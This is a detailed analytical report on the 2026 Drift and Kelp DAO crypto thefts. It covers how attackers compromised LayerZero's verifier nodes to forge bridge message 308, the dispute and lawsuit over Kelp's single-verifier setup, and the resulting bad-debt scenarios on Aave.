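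In roughly the first day, customers redeemed 216,480 DFX for about $2,250 in total, according to The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026). They gave up claims with a face value of more than $216,000, so Drift has repaid these customers only about 1% of that amount.

How much the others will get depends mostly on the exchange's revenue. DL News' *Drift to issue 'recovery tokens' in wake of $295m hack* estimated in May that full repayment could take nearly eight years. It assumed that Tether and the partners would contribute all of their $147 million or so, and that the exchange would keep earning the $19 million it earned in 2025:

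$$\frac{295-147}{19} \approx 7.8 \text{ years}.$$

This is probably too hopeful. Some of Tether's money is for market makers, and only 60% to 90% of the exchange's net revenue goes into the pool. The rebuilt exchange may also earn much less than the old one, which averaged roughly $52,000 a day in 2025. After the first day, it had contributed 31 USDT, which implies revenue of about $52 at the lowest rate of 60%. A single day just after a relaunch is a poor basis for a forecast, and it may not have been a full day, but revenue would have to grow about a thousandfold to match the assumption.

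Woodard's estimate, also from May, was about 15 cents on the dollar, with 12 cents coming from existing assets and promised contributions and three from five years of trading at roughly half the earlier volume. More than half of the 12 cents depended on the $20 million insurance fund, which Drift had said its token holders would vote on. Woodard wondered what would stop them from voting to give themselves the money, but thought this unlikely. The Block described the pool in October as leftover protocol assets, and its size shows that it did not include the insurance fund. Neither Tether nor the partners had contributed anything yet.

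By the end of September various parties had frozen about $9.2 million of the stolen funds. Recovering all of it and adding it to the October pool would have raised each DFX to about four cents. The attackers still controlled most of the rest. *Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash* (Stone, 2026) reports that they sent another $61 million in ether through the mixer Tornado Cash on 20 October.

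### Velocity

Drift had planned to reopen by the end of June, but instead it announced its new name on 1 July and began with a private test. Blockworks says the exchange reopened to everyone on 21 September, when it dropped its list of approved users, while Solana Compass' profile of Drift Protocol gives 29 September. On 29 September, Cindy Leow, one of the founders, stepped down and a new team took over. Another founder, David Lu, stayed to work on recovering the stolen money.

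Velocity is a smaller business than Drift was. It runs an adapted version of Drift's code at a new address with new keys, and concentrates on perpetual futures. Drift's strategy vaults have not returned, according to Solana Compass. The attackers had used one to pose as a trading firm, and other projects had relied on the vaults to earn interest for their customers.

Velocity had been fully open for about a month when it stopped accepting deposits and new customers on 31 October. Two days earlier, hackers had stolen $6.3 billion from Binance, a theft described in Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026), and Velocity wanted to prevent them from passing the money through it. Existing customers could still trade and withdraw.

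On 25 November Velocity halted trading as well, after its developers found a bug that let its insurance fund pay out more than it should. It fixed the bug and resumed trading the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Velocity Restores Solana Derivatives Trading After Fixing Insurance Fund Bug*. Velocity said no customer had lost money, but did not say whether any money had left the insurance fund. The security firm OtterSec had reviewed the new code over the summer and reported 154 findings, none critical.

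Deposits and registrations remained closed after the fix, with no date for reopening. In June, Drift had called the relaunched exchange "the recovery engine" for its victims. For now, their recovery depends on trades by customers who joined before November.

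## The theft from Kelp DAO's bridge on 18 April

The attackers who robbed Kelp DAO were already inside LayerZero's systems when Drift lost its deposits on 1 April. LayerZero Labs ran both the messaging service that Kelp's bridge used and the only verifier that the bridge required. The attackers had infected a LayerZero developer's computer on 6 March, and on 30 March they began using the developer's logins to explore the company's servers. On 18 April they fed false data to the verifier, which confirmed a transfer that nobody had made. The bridge then paid them 116,500 rsETH.

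The details of the break-in come from the report that LayerZero (2026) published on 18 May with contributions from the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike. Outsiders cannot check most of the report, but the forged message left a record on public blockchains that several other firms have examined independently.

### How a message gets from Unichain to Ethereum

When someone moves rsETH from Unichain, a Layer 2, back to Ethereum, Kelp's contract on Unichain destroys the tokens and passes a message to a LayerZero contract called the Endpoint. The message contains a recipient and an amount. It also gets a number one higher than that of the previous message on the same route.

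The verifier then has to confirm that this happened. Its servers are not part of either blockchain. They look for the message on Unichain by querying RPC nodes, which are servers that report a blockchain's state. They wait for more blocks to follow the message, in case Unichain drops the transaction, and then sign a statement of what the message contained. Kelp's route required 42 blocks, which takes about 42 seconds, according to Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026).

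On Ethereum, another LayerZero contract, the message library, checks that the signatures come from the verifiers listed for that route. The Endpoint on Ethereum then delivers the message to Kelp's contract. That contract confirms that the message names the right counterpart on Unichain, then releases the rsETH.

These contracts can check a signature, a sender and a number, but they cannot check whether anyone destroyed tokens on Unichain. They depend on the verifier for that, and the verifier depends on its RPC nodes.

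LayerZero's verifier used three signing servers and required signatures from two of them, which protects against one stolen key or one faulty machine. Hypernative found that two of the three signed the forged message. The two-signature requirement did not help because the signing servers were all reading the same false data.

### One required verifier or two

The owner of a LayerZero application can name required and optional verifiers. All of the required verifiers and a set number of the optional ones must sign the same contents. Kelp's route from Unichain had one required verifier and no optional ones. LayerZero and Kelp disagree about who was responsible for that choice.

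With two required verifiers, an attacker has to deceive both about the same message at the same time. Suppose the chance of deceiving any one verifier in a given year is 1 in 20. If the two share no weaknesses, the chance of deceiving both is

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{400}.$$

The price is some reliability, because a message now has to wait whenever either verifier is offline. If each is offline 1% of the time, messages have to wait

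$$1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2\%$$

of the time. For a bridge that holds almost $300 million, this is a very good trade.

The figure of 1 in 400 is too optimistic if the two verifiers, for example, query the same outside provider or run the same node software. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, recommends pairing LayerZero's verifier with one from another company, such as Google Cloud, or running one's own. It concludes that a second independent verifier would have stopped this attack. That is probably right, since the attackers had broken into one company's nodes and nobody has reported that they had access to another verifier's. But they spent six weeks on this operation, and they might have gone after both verifiers or picked an easier target if the bridge had required two.

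### The break-in at LayerZero

Shortly before 13:00 UTC on 6 March, the attackers tricked a developer on the team that ran LayerZero's RPC nodes into downloading a malicious code repository. Within eight minutes, it had installed malware on the developer's Mac. LayerZero did not say what story the attackers told the developer. Drift suspects that a code repository also compromised one of its contributors, although TRM Labs blames a different North Korean group for the Drift theft.

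The malware gave the attackers remote access and let them collect session keys. An online service issues a session key when a user logs in, then accepts it in place of the password. Anyone who steals the key can act as that user while it remains valid. LayerZero required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for all its administrative systems, but the attackers could skip this step because the developer had already completed it in the stolen sessions. The security software on the Mac did not detect the malware.

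The attackers first used the sessions on 30 March, 24 days after infecting the computer. LayerZero does not say whether the original sessions were still valid by then or the attackers had collected new ones. It has since shortened its sessions and now checks the device at every administrative request instead of only at login.

Until 16 April the attackers explored LayerZero's cloud systems, read its code repositories and set up other ways to get back in. The investigators found no attempt to plant code in the repositories and no sign of intrusion beyond the systems that ran the RPC nodes. One developer's login was enough to do serious damage to those systems. LayerZero wrote that developers "no longer hold administrator-equivalent access" to them, which implies that they had it before the theft.

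Between 16 and 18 April the attackers altered two of LayerZero's own nodes, which ran in separate regions. They inserted a program into the memory of the running node software. The program could read each incoming request and change the response. The verifier received false responses about Unichain, while LayerZero's monitoring tools received correct ones. Those tools checked the nodes by querying them and comparing the responses with those from elsewhere, so they gave the company no warning.

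Mandiant recovered two parts of this program from files the node software saved when it crashed, but not the part that selected which answers to change. The investigators know what the program did on 18 April but may never know its full capabilities.

The verifier also used nodes run by outside providers, so altering two nodes was not enough. On 18 April the attackers flooded the outside nodes with traffic until the verifier could no longer get answers from them. The verifier's software was designed to rely on whichever nodes still responded during an outage, so it relied on the two that the attackers had altered.

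This kind of fallback makes sense when missing answers are accidental, as they usually are, but it is dangerous in a system that releases money. An attacker who cannot corrupt an honest source can often stop it from answering. If the verifier had stopped signing when it lost its outside sources, the flood would only have delayed people's transfers. LayerZero now requires several independent sources to agree before its verifier signs.

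### What changed between LayerZero's two accounts

LayerZero had published its first account, the *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), on 19 April, the day after the theft. It described the two compromised nodes, the selective false answers and the flood, all of which the later investigation confirmed. It did not mention a developer or explain how the attackers had gained access to the nodes.

Other early accounts had the same gap. TRM Labs described months of social engineering at Drift, but for Kelp it described only the nodes and the flood, which made the attack look purely technical. The May report showed that the attackers had also started this breach by deceiving a person.

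*rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), a public dashboard that tracked the incident in April, came close to identifying how the attackers got into the nodes. It listed this as an open question and raised the possibility that they had manipulated an operator, based on the habits of TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that investigators blame.

The two accounts also differ on what the attackers did to the nodes. In April LayerZero wrote that the attackers had swapped the node software for a malicious version, and both TRM Labs and OpenZeppelin repeated this. In May LayerZero wrote that they had altered the running software in memory. Defenders would catch a swap by routinely comparing the program file on a server with the official version, but this check would miss a change made only in memory. The evidence for the May account is stronger, because Mandiant found the malicious code in saved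 copies of the memory.

The April statement also described LayerZero's security more favorably. It said the company ran detection software on every device, gave people only the access they needed, and kept the two nodes independent, with no direct connection. By May it was clear that the detection software had missed the malware, the developer's access had been far too broad, and the attackers had reached both nodes through one person's sessions. Kelp had objected that the term "RPC spoofing", which LayerZero used for the incident, understated it, according to CryptoPotato's *After Disputing LayerZero Claims, KelpDAO Prepares Chainlink CCIP Migration* (2026). The May report supports Kelp's objection, since the attackers spent more than two weeks in LayerZero's cloud systems before they altered anything the verifier used.

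The April and May accounts also differ on a smaller point, when the flood began. In April LayerZero said it lasted from 10:20 to 11:40 Pacific time (17:20 to 18:40 UTC). The May timeline starts it at 16:30 UTC and does not mention the change. The theft was at 17:35 UTC, so the outside nodes had been under attack for either 15 minutes or more than an hour before it. If the May timeline is correct, LayerZero had an hour in which the loss of its outside sources could have alerted someone.

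### Message 308

The verifier's signed statement about the forged message reached Ethereum at 17:33:35 UTC, according to the *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* dashboard. The message then had to be recorded as verified and delivered, two steps that LayerZero allows anyone to carry out once the verifiers have signed. The dashboard traces both steps to a new wallet funded through the mixer Tornado Cash. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) also traces the delivery to a wallet the attacker controlled, so Hypernative's attribution of it to LayerZero's own delivery service looks like a mistake. The bridge released the rsETH at 17:35:35.

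The message numbers alone show that the message was forged. Ethereum had accepted message 308 from Unichain, but Unichain's own count showed only 307 messages sent, as Aave pointed out two days later. Nobody had destroyed any rsETH on Unichain to match the payout.

The amount was also impossible. Unichain had only about 49 rsETH in total, so the message reported the destruction of more than 2,300 times as much rsETH as existed there. SQD's *The KelpDAO rsETH bridge exploit, reproduced from onchain data* (2026), by a company that sells blockchain data, compares it with every genuine transfer on the route up to late August:

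| Unichain to Ethereum | rsETH |
|---|---|
| Forged message 308 | 116,500 |
| All genuine transfers combined | 30,479 |
| Largest genuine transfer | 1,000 |
| Genuine message 308 | 0.001 |

The largest genuine transfer may have come after the theft. Hypernative calculates that the forged amount was 327 times the largest earlier transfer into the bridge contract, which would make that earlier transfer about 356 rsETH.

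The attackers cannot have intercepted a real message and changed the amount, because the real message 308 did not exist until after the theft. At 06:13 UTC on 19 April, more than twelve and a half hours after the payout, somebody on Unichain sent 0.001 rsETH, worth about $2.50, to Ethereum. Unichain gave this transfer the next free number, which was 308. The attackers had used that number before the route reached it. According to SQD, the 0.001 rsETH never arrived, because Ethereum had already processed a message numbered 308.

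Using a future number was easy because LayerZero identifies a message by its route and number, which anyone can predict, and leaves out the recipient and amount. SQD does not consider this a flaw in itself, since the verifier is supposed to confirm the message's contents. But it meant that nothing else in the system confirmed them.

The attackers took 116,500 of the 116,723 rsETH in the bridge, or 99.8%. They had presumably looked up the balance first, since they took a round number just below it. Hypernative gives a starting balance of 156,874 rsETH and concludes that the theft took 74%. Aave's figure of 116,723 is more reliable because it is the balance one block before the theft, while Hypernative's seems to include roughly 40,000 rsETH that entered the bridge afterwards.

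SQD's trace of the transaction also shows that the bridge transferred rsETH it already held and did not create any. Kelp DAO stressed this point in *Incident Response · April 19, 2026* (2026) and told holders on Ethereum that the staked ether behind their tokens was intact. That was correct, but it offered little reassurance to people who held rsETH on other blockchains.

### Kelp's pause and the second message

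Kelp paused its contracts at 18:21 UTC, 46 minutes after the theft. Drift had taken almost two and a half hours to do the same. Kelp used its emergency multisig to pause deposits, withdrawals, the price feed and the rsETH token with a single command. Two minutes later, according to the dashboard, Kelp froze the wallet that had received the stolen tokens.

The first message went from signature to payout in two minutes, too fast for even an excellent response to stop it. Hypernative says it detected the payout in the same block and alerted its customers, but by then the rsETH had left the bridge. The attackers split it among seven wallets within about five minutes, then used much of it as collateral for loans.

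The attackers then tried to steal another 40,000 rsETH. At 18:25:47, less than three minutes after the wallet freeze, LayerZero's verifier confirmed a second forged message, number 309. The verifier was still reading the altered nodes 50 minutes after the theft. The attackers tried to deliver the message at 18:26 and 18:28, but both attempts failed. The Block attributes the failures to the general pause, but the error recorded on Ethereum points more specifically to the freeze on the receiving wallet, which is also Aave's explanation.

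The bridge held only 223 rsETH after the theft, but according to the dashboard it held about 40,357 by the time of the second attempt. Most of the increase probably came from stolen rsETH that the attackers had sent back through the bridge to Arbitrum. If the second message had worked, they would have stolen those tokens again while keeping their new claims to them on Arbitrum.

At that day's prices, the pause saved about $100 million. Kelp later said it had stopped two further forged transactions, according to CryptoPotato. The Block found that both failed attempts carried the same message, so the attackers had forged only one more message and tried to deliver it twice.

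Kelp first acknowledged the incident publicly at 20:10 UTC. By then an independent investigator known as ZachXBT had already reported the theft.

### Which defences held

In its May report, LayerZero divided the bridge's defences into five layers and judged each one:

| Layer | Who was responsible, according to LayerZero | Outcome on 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent verifiers | The application, meaning Kelp | Failed: only one, so no other verifier could disagree |
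| Waiting for enough blocks on Unichain | LayerZero, as operator of the verifier | Not bypassed, but useless against false data |
| Protection of the signing keys | LayerZero | Held: no sign that the attackers obtained them |
| Protection of the verifier's data sources | LayerZero | Failed: attackers altered the internal nodes and flooded the outside ones |
| Signature check on Ethereum | The contract | Held: the signatures were valid |

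The technical findings fit the public record, but the two layers that were not breached did not protect Kelp. The attackers did not need to steal the signing keys because they could get LayerZero's own servers to sign with them. The check on Ethereum correctly confirmed that those servers had signed the message.

The 42-block wait has the same problem. It protects a bridge from a real transaction that Unichain later drops, but an attacker who controls the verifier's view of Unichain can invent both the transaction and the 42 blocks that follow it.

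LayerZero's list does not mention checks on the amount transferred. According to Hypernative, Kelp's bridge contract did not limit the size of a transfer or the daily total, and it did not compare the amount with the supply on the other blockchain. Hypernative sells monitoring for such cases, so it has a reason to stress these gaps. But a rule against accepting more rsETH from Unichain than existed there would have blocked the forged message, even with a single verifier and false data.

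OpenZeppelin argues that an ordinary audit would not have caught the problem, because auditors review the contracts' code and usually do not examine how a project has configured an outside service or what happens if that service's servers fail. This is a fair description of most audits, although OpenZeppelin also sells the broader reviews it recommends. Before the theft, anyone could look up the number of required verifiers on Ethereum. Checking the other layer that failed would have required access to LayerZero's internal systems, which Kelp and its depositors did not have.

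## Who was responsible for the single verifier

LayerZero and Kelp were both at fault. Kelp controlled the setting that made LayerZero Labs its only verifier and, according to LayerZero, had reduced the number of verifiers from two. But LayerZero agreed to be the only check on a bridge that could release $292 million on one false message, LayerZero's staff had apparently raised no objection, and the attackers got in through LayerZero's servers. Two days after the theft, Hypernative (2026) concluded that two independent failures had combined, one at Kelp and one at LayerZero. Later evidence supports that conclusion.

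### Whether LayerZero warned Kelp

In its statement of 19 April, LayerZero wrote that it and others had advised Kelp to use several verifiers, and that Kelp had chosen one anyway. As evidence, it showed a screenshot of its integration checklist, which is general guidance for all developers. It did not publish any message it had sent to Kelp.

Kelp replied the next day that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never made a specific recommendation there, according to Unchained. CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) examined a longer memo that Kelp published on 5 May. In it, Kelp said LayerZero staff had discussed Kelp's configuration in eight meetings over about two and a half years without warning that a single verifier was a serious risk.

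The memo included screenshots of Telegram messages. In one, a LayerZero employee tells Kelp there is "no problem on using defaults". The employee adds that Kelp may have wanted a custom verifier setup, but leaves that to Kelp's team. CoinDesk could not authenticate the screenshot. In the reply CoinDesk quotes, LayerZero disputes other parts of the memo but does not deny the message.

If the message is genuine, it supports Kelp's case, though less than Kelp suggests. It does not mention the number of verifiers, and the employee left the decision to Kelp. But on 8 May LayerZero (2026) wrote that its defaults were meant "for testing only", and that a live application should not use them unless it wanted LayerZero Labs to make all its security decisions. An employee who knew that rule is unlikely to have written "no problem" to a company about to launch a bridge.

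Evercrest Technologies, the company behind Kelp, made a stronger allegation when it sued LayerZero in September. The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero* (2026) reports that Evercrest dates the "no problem" advice to 2 February 2024 and alleges that LayerZero directed it on 21 March 2024 to use the same single-verifier setup as another bridge. Such an instruction would be much harder for LayerZero to explain than a casual approval. However, the attackers used the Unichain route, and Unichain did not open to the public until February 2025, so neither message can have been about that route. At most, the messages set a pattern that Kelp followed for later routes.

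Evercrest also alleges that, before the theft, LayerZero warned another developer, USDT0, about the risks of default verifier settings. If so, LayerZero understood the danger, which makes it more awkward that it has not produced any warning it sent to Kelp.

### Two meanings of "default"

Kelp's other defence is that a single verifier was LayerZero's own default. "Default" here can mean either the fallback settings LayerZero has chosen or the LayerZero example files that developers copy and edit. According to LayerZero's documentation, the contracts use the fallback settings, which can differ between routes, if a developer sets nothing for a route. Kelp relies mostly on the example files, while LayerZero mostly discusses the fallback settings.

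LayerZero's published examples favour Kelp. CoinDesk reports that LayerZero's quickstart guide and its official example on GitHub both listed LayerZero Labs as the required verifier, with no optional ones. LayerZero answered that its single-verifier templates point to a "DeadDVN", a contract that rejects every message until the developer chooses real verifiers. That does not seem to match the examples CoinDesk describes, which named LayerZero's own verifier.

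LayerZero said in May 2026 that its fallback settings required more than one verifier on almost all routes, but that does not show what the settings were when Kelp built its bridge. Banteg, a developer at the DeFi service Yearn Finance, said LayerZero's default was the same setup that the company had criticised after the theft. However, Unchained reported that Banteg could not prove which configuration Kelp had first deployed.

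### The change from two verifiers to one

LayerZero's best evidence is the configuration history. On 5 May its spokesperson told CoinDesk that Kelp had started with several verifiers and "then manually downgraded to a 1/1". In the report of 18 May, LayerZero Labs repeated that the bridge's owner had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. LayerZero is unlikely to have invented this change, since anyone can look it up on the blockchain.

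According to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*, Kelp says LayerZero approved the configuration. That does not contradict LayerZero's claim that Kelp reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. But if Kelp did make that change by hand, it did not simply leave the fallback settings in place, and its description of the setup as a "default" is misleading.

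Both companies could be telling the truth. If LayerZero told Kelp in March 2024 to match another bridge's single-verifier setup, somebody at Kelp still had to enter the setting, and the blockchain would show that manual change but not the conversation that led to it. LayerZero's report does not give the date of the change, so it is hard to compare the change with the messages Evercrest cites.

According to the report, the account that could change the bridge's verifiers was an ordinary account with a single key. Kelp had a multisig for emergency pauses, but anyone with that one key could have changed who verified its messages. Nobody has suggested that the attackers used this account, but the lack of protection is hard to reconcile with the view of Runtime Verification, a smart contract auditing firm, that Kelp "was not cutting corners".

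### What the 47% figure measures

Kelp also argued that its setup was common. It cited a count by Dune, a company that publishes blockchain data, covering about 2,665 LayerZero contracts that had been active over 90 days. yyctrader, in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, gives the breakdown:

| Verifiers required | Share of active contracts |
|---|---|
| One | About 47% |
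| Two | About 45% |
| Three or more | About 5% |

Roughly 1,250 contracts used a single verifier. According to CoinDesk, more than $4.5 billion in market value was exposed to the same kind of attack.

Many reports, including some by The Block, turned this into 47% of LayerZero *applications*, but Dune counted contracts. An application usually has a contract on each blockchain it serves, so a token on sixteen blockchains could count sixteen times. LayerZero said on 8 May that Kelp was one application and made up 0.14% of the total, which implies

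$$\frac{1}{0.0014} \approx 714$$

applications, far fewer than 2,665. Dune also measured each contract's "security floor", presumably its weakest route, so a contract with one weak route and ten strong ones may still fall in the first row.

The picture also changes if we count money. LayerZero said the theft affected about 0.36% of the value of assets on its system. If that refers to the stolen $292 million, the total was about

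$$\frac{\$292 \text{ million}}{0.0036} \approx \$81 \text{ billion},$$

and the $4.5 billion behind single verifiers was less than 6% of it. This is a rough comparison, because LayerZero did not explain how it calculated the percentage. But it suggests that the projects with the most money mostly used two verifiers or more, and that Kelp was more unusual for its size than the 47% implies.

Some of the others had no second verifier available to them. According to CoinDesk, LayerZero's documentation in May still listed its own verifier as the only one available on at least two blockchains. LayerZero's guide to adding a second verifier tells developers facing this problem to run their own, wait for another company to offer one, or postpone using that blockchain. Kelp does not have this excuse if its bridge had previously used two verifiers.

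The count is at least as damaging to LayerZero. Even if it had consistently told developers to use several verifiers, nearly half of the active contracts still used only one, so the advice was not working. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had previously audited LayerZero, also said he had reported the same attack pattern to its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, and that LayerZero had rejected the report. LayerZero replied that the programme covers only its protocol, because otherwise anyone could launch an application, appoint themselves its only verifier, forge a message and claim a reward. That is a good reason not to pay Somraaj, but LayerZero could still have acted on his warning.

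Kelp also alleged that LayerZero's verifier and one run by the company Nethermind shared many administrator addresses, which would suggest that the two were less independent than they looked. CoinDesk did not verify the allegation. According to LayerZero's report, administrators can only pass on messages that the verifier's servers have already signed, so even if the allegation is true, they could delay a message or take the verifier's fees but could not forge a message.

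### The apology of 8 May

Three weeks after the theft, LayerZero apologised. It said it had done "a terrible job" of communicating, had not policed what its verifier was securing, and had made a mistake by letting it act alone for high-value transactions. In *LayerZero apologizes for response to major DeFi hack*, Brownell (2026) called this a significant walkback.

The concession was real but limited. LayerZero did not say that its staff had approved Kelp's setup, and it did not withdraw its claim that Kelp had ignored advice. It repeated that the protocol itself was unaffected. It attributed the break-in on its servers to the Lazarus Group and named no weakness in its own security. It did not admit until the 18 May report that a developer's login had far too much access.

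LayerZero wrote in the apology that it "simply didn't see" the risk. That is difficult to accept, because the number of verifiers on every route is public. LayerZero's signing service now checks this number before signing anything. The day after the theft, LayerZero announced a policy of refusing single-verifier applications. If it could adopt that policy in a day, it could have done so years earlier. In the May report, LayerZero explained that it had previously signed for whatever configuration an application's owner chose. This deliberate policy left developers free to make a bad choice.

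The apology also disclosed that about three and a half years earlier, a member of LayerZero's multisig had used the hardware wallet meant for that account to make a personal trade. LayerZero removed the signer and replaced the wallets. The attackers did not use this multisig, but it sets the default configuration for every route, so a thief who controlled it could threaten any application that relies on the defaults. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that LayerZero plans to raise the multisig's signing requirement from three of five signatures to seven of ten.

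### What LayerZero changed

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any route on which it is the only required verifier. An application can still rely on a single verifier if another company agrees to run it, because LayerZero did not change the blockchain contracts, which enforce whatever setup the application's owner chooses.

LayerZero also raised the fallback settings, but its statements give different numbers. On 8 May it promised five required verifiers where possible and at least three everywhere. On 18 May it mentioned only the minimum of three. LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates* (2026), published on 4 June, scheduled the change for 9 July and said that some routes would get more than three verifiers, but it still described two as secure. The day after the change, *Ongoing Security Updates 7/10* (2026) reported that only about 0.5% of routes still needed it. In August LayerZero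 extended the minimum of three to the older version of its system, according to *Ongoing Security Updates 8/7* (2026).

The new defaults don't affect an application that has chosen its own settings, as LayerZero says Kelp had. The refusal to sign as the only verifier matters more here, because it would have forced Kelp to add a second verifier or find a different one.

LayerZero replaced the cloud systems that the attackers had entered instead of trying to clean them, and did not carry over any old logins. At least two people must now review any change that gives someone greater access. LayerZero is also writing a second version of its verifier software and plans to require both versions to agree, so that a fault in one is less likely to let a false message through. In May it was still developing an alarm that would go off when its verifier receives blockchain data that other observers do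 not find on the chain, as happened on 18 April.

### The move to Chainlink

Kelp announced on 5 May that it would move rsETH to a system run by Chainlink, a LayerZero competitor. The Block reported in *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit* (2026) that Chainlink requires at least 16 independent operators to validate each transfer, and that Kelp was the first major project to leave LayerZero after the theft. Solv Protocol followed within days, with more than $700 million in tokenised bitcoin. 채 (2026) reported in *레이어제로 해킹 후폭풍, BitGo·크라켄·와이오밍까지 150억달러 대이탈* that by August the custodian BitGo, the exchange Kraken and the US state of Wyoming, which issues its own stablecoin, had also left.

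Chainlink says that assets worth $15 billion have moved to its system. It has an interest in reporting a large number, and a Chainlink representative, Zach Rynes, had publicly accused LayerZero of deflecting responsibility. Still, the names on the list show that LayerZero lost important customers because of the theft.

LayerZero argues that its design limited the damage. It wrote in April that if all applications shared the same security, one breach could have put every one of them at risk, whereas this attack compromised only Kelp's application. Nobody has reported a forged message to any other application, though the theft also left the lender Aave facing bad debt. But the attackers controlled the Unichain data that LayerZero's verifier received, so any other application that relied on that verifier alone for messages from Unichain was probably exposed too. The attackers may have chosen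 Kelp's bridge simply because it held the most money.

### The lawsuit

On 24 September, Evercrest sued two LayerZero companies and their co-founder Bryan Pellegrino in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. It alleges negligence, negligent misrepresentation and defamation, and seeks compensation and punitive damages. The defamation claim concerns public statements by LayerZero, including Pellegrino's, blaming Kelp for the setup. Evercrest says customers have withdrawn more than $650 million from Kelp since the theft, and that the theft disrupted its plans for a stablecoin, which it later dropped.

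The misrepresentation claim depends on what LayerZero told Kelp about its verifier. Evercrest says LayerZero described a system with backups in several locations, monitoring and alerts, and assured it that the worst a compromised verifier could do was "fail to verify a message correctly". A customer could easily take that to mean a genuine transfer might get stuck, but LayerZero's lawyers could argue that approving a false message is also a failure to verify it correctly.

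Under British Columbia's Negligence Act, the court can divide a loss according to each side's share of the fault. Kelp's decision to lower the number of verifiers could therefore reduce what Evercrest recovers, even if LayerZero was negligent. Pellegrino called the claim "meritless" and said he would defend himself. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement since.

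## How the Kelp theft spread to Aave and other lenders

The attackers pledged most of the rsETH they took from Kelp's bridge as collateral on lending protocols and borrowed about $236 million in ether and staked ether against it, all within the 46 minutes before Kelp paused its contracts. About $193 million of that came from Aave. This left Aave with collateral that might no longer cover its loans, and depositors, many of whom had never owned rsETH, withdrew roughly $9 billion in two days.

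### Loan-to-value, health factor and utilization

The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the size of a loan divided by the value of its collateral. Aave's ordinary LTV limit for rsETH on Ethereum was 0.05%, which made the token almost useless as collateral. But Aave has a separate setting, called e-mode, for assets whose prices move together. A governance proposal from January, *Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance*, let customers in e-mode borrow WETH worth up to 93% of the rsETH they pledged.

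That limit applies when a customer takes out the loan. Interest and price changes can push the ratio higher later, and liquidators may step in once it passes a second limit, the liquidation threshold, which was 95%. Aave expresses the distance to that point as a health factor:

$$\text{health factor} = \frac{\text{collateral} \times 0.95}{\text{debt}}$$

A loan at the full 93% starts with a health factor of about 1.02. Below 1, anyone can liquidate it.

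Utilization is the share of a pool's deposits that borrowers have taken. If depositors have put in 100 WETH and borrowers hold 90, utilization is 90% and depositors can withdraw only 10 WETH. At 100%, a depositor who wants to withdraw has to wait until a borrower repays or someone else deposits. *The Butterfly Effect Comes to DeFi* (Cipolaro, 2026) points out that Aave cannot call in a loan. It relies instead on interest rates that rise automatically with utilization, which should persuade borrowers to repay.

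### Why the attackers borrowed instead of selling

Selling 116,500 rsETH at once would have crushed the price. Suppose a market holds 10,000 ether and rsETH of the same value, and works by the constant-product rule described earlier for CarbonVote. Someone who sells it rsETH officially worth 50,000 ether receives

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 50{,}000}{10{,}000 + 50{,}000} \approx 8{,}333$$

ether, about 17% of the official value. Aave's contracts multiply the number of tokens by the oracle's price, so the 53,000th rsETH counts for as much as the first. For a borrower who never intends to repay, a loan is a sale at up to 93% of the official price, whatever the quantity.

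It also moved the attackers out of a token that Kelp could freeze and into ether, which has no issuer that can freeze it. Kelp froze the receiving wallet 48 minutes after the theft.

According to Aave, the attackers pledged 89,567 rsETH in eight positions, two on Ethereum and six on Arbitrum. They borrowed 82,650 WETH and 821 wstETH, a form of staked ether. The collateral was officially worth $221.4 million and the loans $193.2 million, so they borrowed about 87% of the collateral's official value. One Arbitrum account borrowed only 43% of its collateral's value, about $11 million less than its limit. Aave does not explain why.

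The largest position, on Ethereum, held 53,000 rsETH worth $131.07 million against $121.29 million of WETH. Its health factor was

$$\frac{131.07 \times 0.95}{121.29} \approx 1.03,$$

so to Aave's contracts it was a sound loan. If Kelp had reduced the value of every rsETH by 15.12%, one of the outcomes Aave considered, the collateral would have been worth

$$131.07 \times (1 - 0.1512) \approx \$111.25 \text{ million},$$

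which leaves a gap of about $10 million that no liquidator would fill.

### Two ways to divide the loss

How much Aave would lose depended on a decision by Kelp. Before the theft, Kelp held staked ether to back 629,689 rsETH. By 20 April the bridge held only 40,373 rsETH against 152,577 claims on other blockchains, which left 112,204 claims unbacked. Aave modelled two ways of dealing with the unbacked claims.

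In the first, Kelp would treat every holder on every blockchain alike. The missing backing would reduce each token's value by

$$\frac{112{,}204}{629{,}689 + 112{,}204} = 15.12\%.$$

In the second, Kelp would leave rsETH on Ethereum at full value, and holders elsewhere would have only what remained in the bridge:

$$\frac{40{,}373}{152{,}577} = 26.46\%.$$

Each token on an L2 would then lose almost three quarters of its value. Aave simulated 119 borrowers' positions under each scenario and estimated the bad debt in its pools:

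| Pool | Bad debt if all holders share | Share of pool | Bad debt if only L2 holders pay | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum WETH | $91.8 million | 1.54% | None | 0% |
| Arbitrum WETH | $10.3 million | 3.11% | $88.4 million | 26.67% |
| Mantle WETH | $10.4 million | 9.54% | $77.7 million | 71.45% |
| Base WETH | $6.1 million | 3.00% | $47.5 million | 23.28% |
| Ink WETH | $1.7 million | 2.23% | $13.9 million | 18.00% |
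| All pools, including smaller ones | $123.7 million | | $230.1 million | |

The same shortfall produces almost twice as much bad debt in the second case because each loan is backed by more collateral than it needs, and this excess absorbs losses before Aave's depositors do. A 15% cut uses up the excess collateral of all rsETH borrowers, including the large group on Ethereum, and also falls on people who hold rsETH without borrowing against it. A 74% cut exceeds the excess collateral on the L2s, while the excess on Ethereum absorbs none of the loss.

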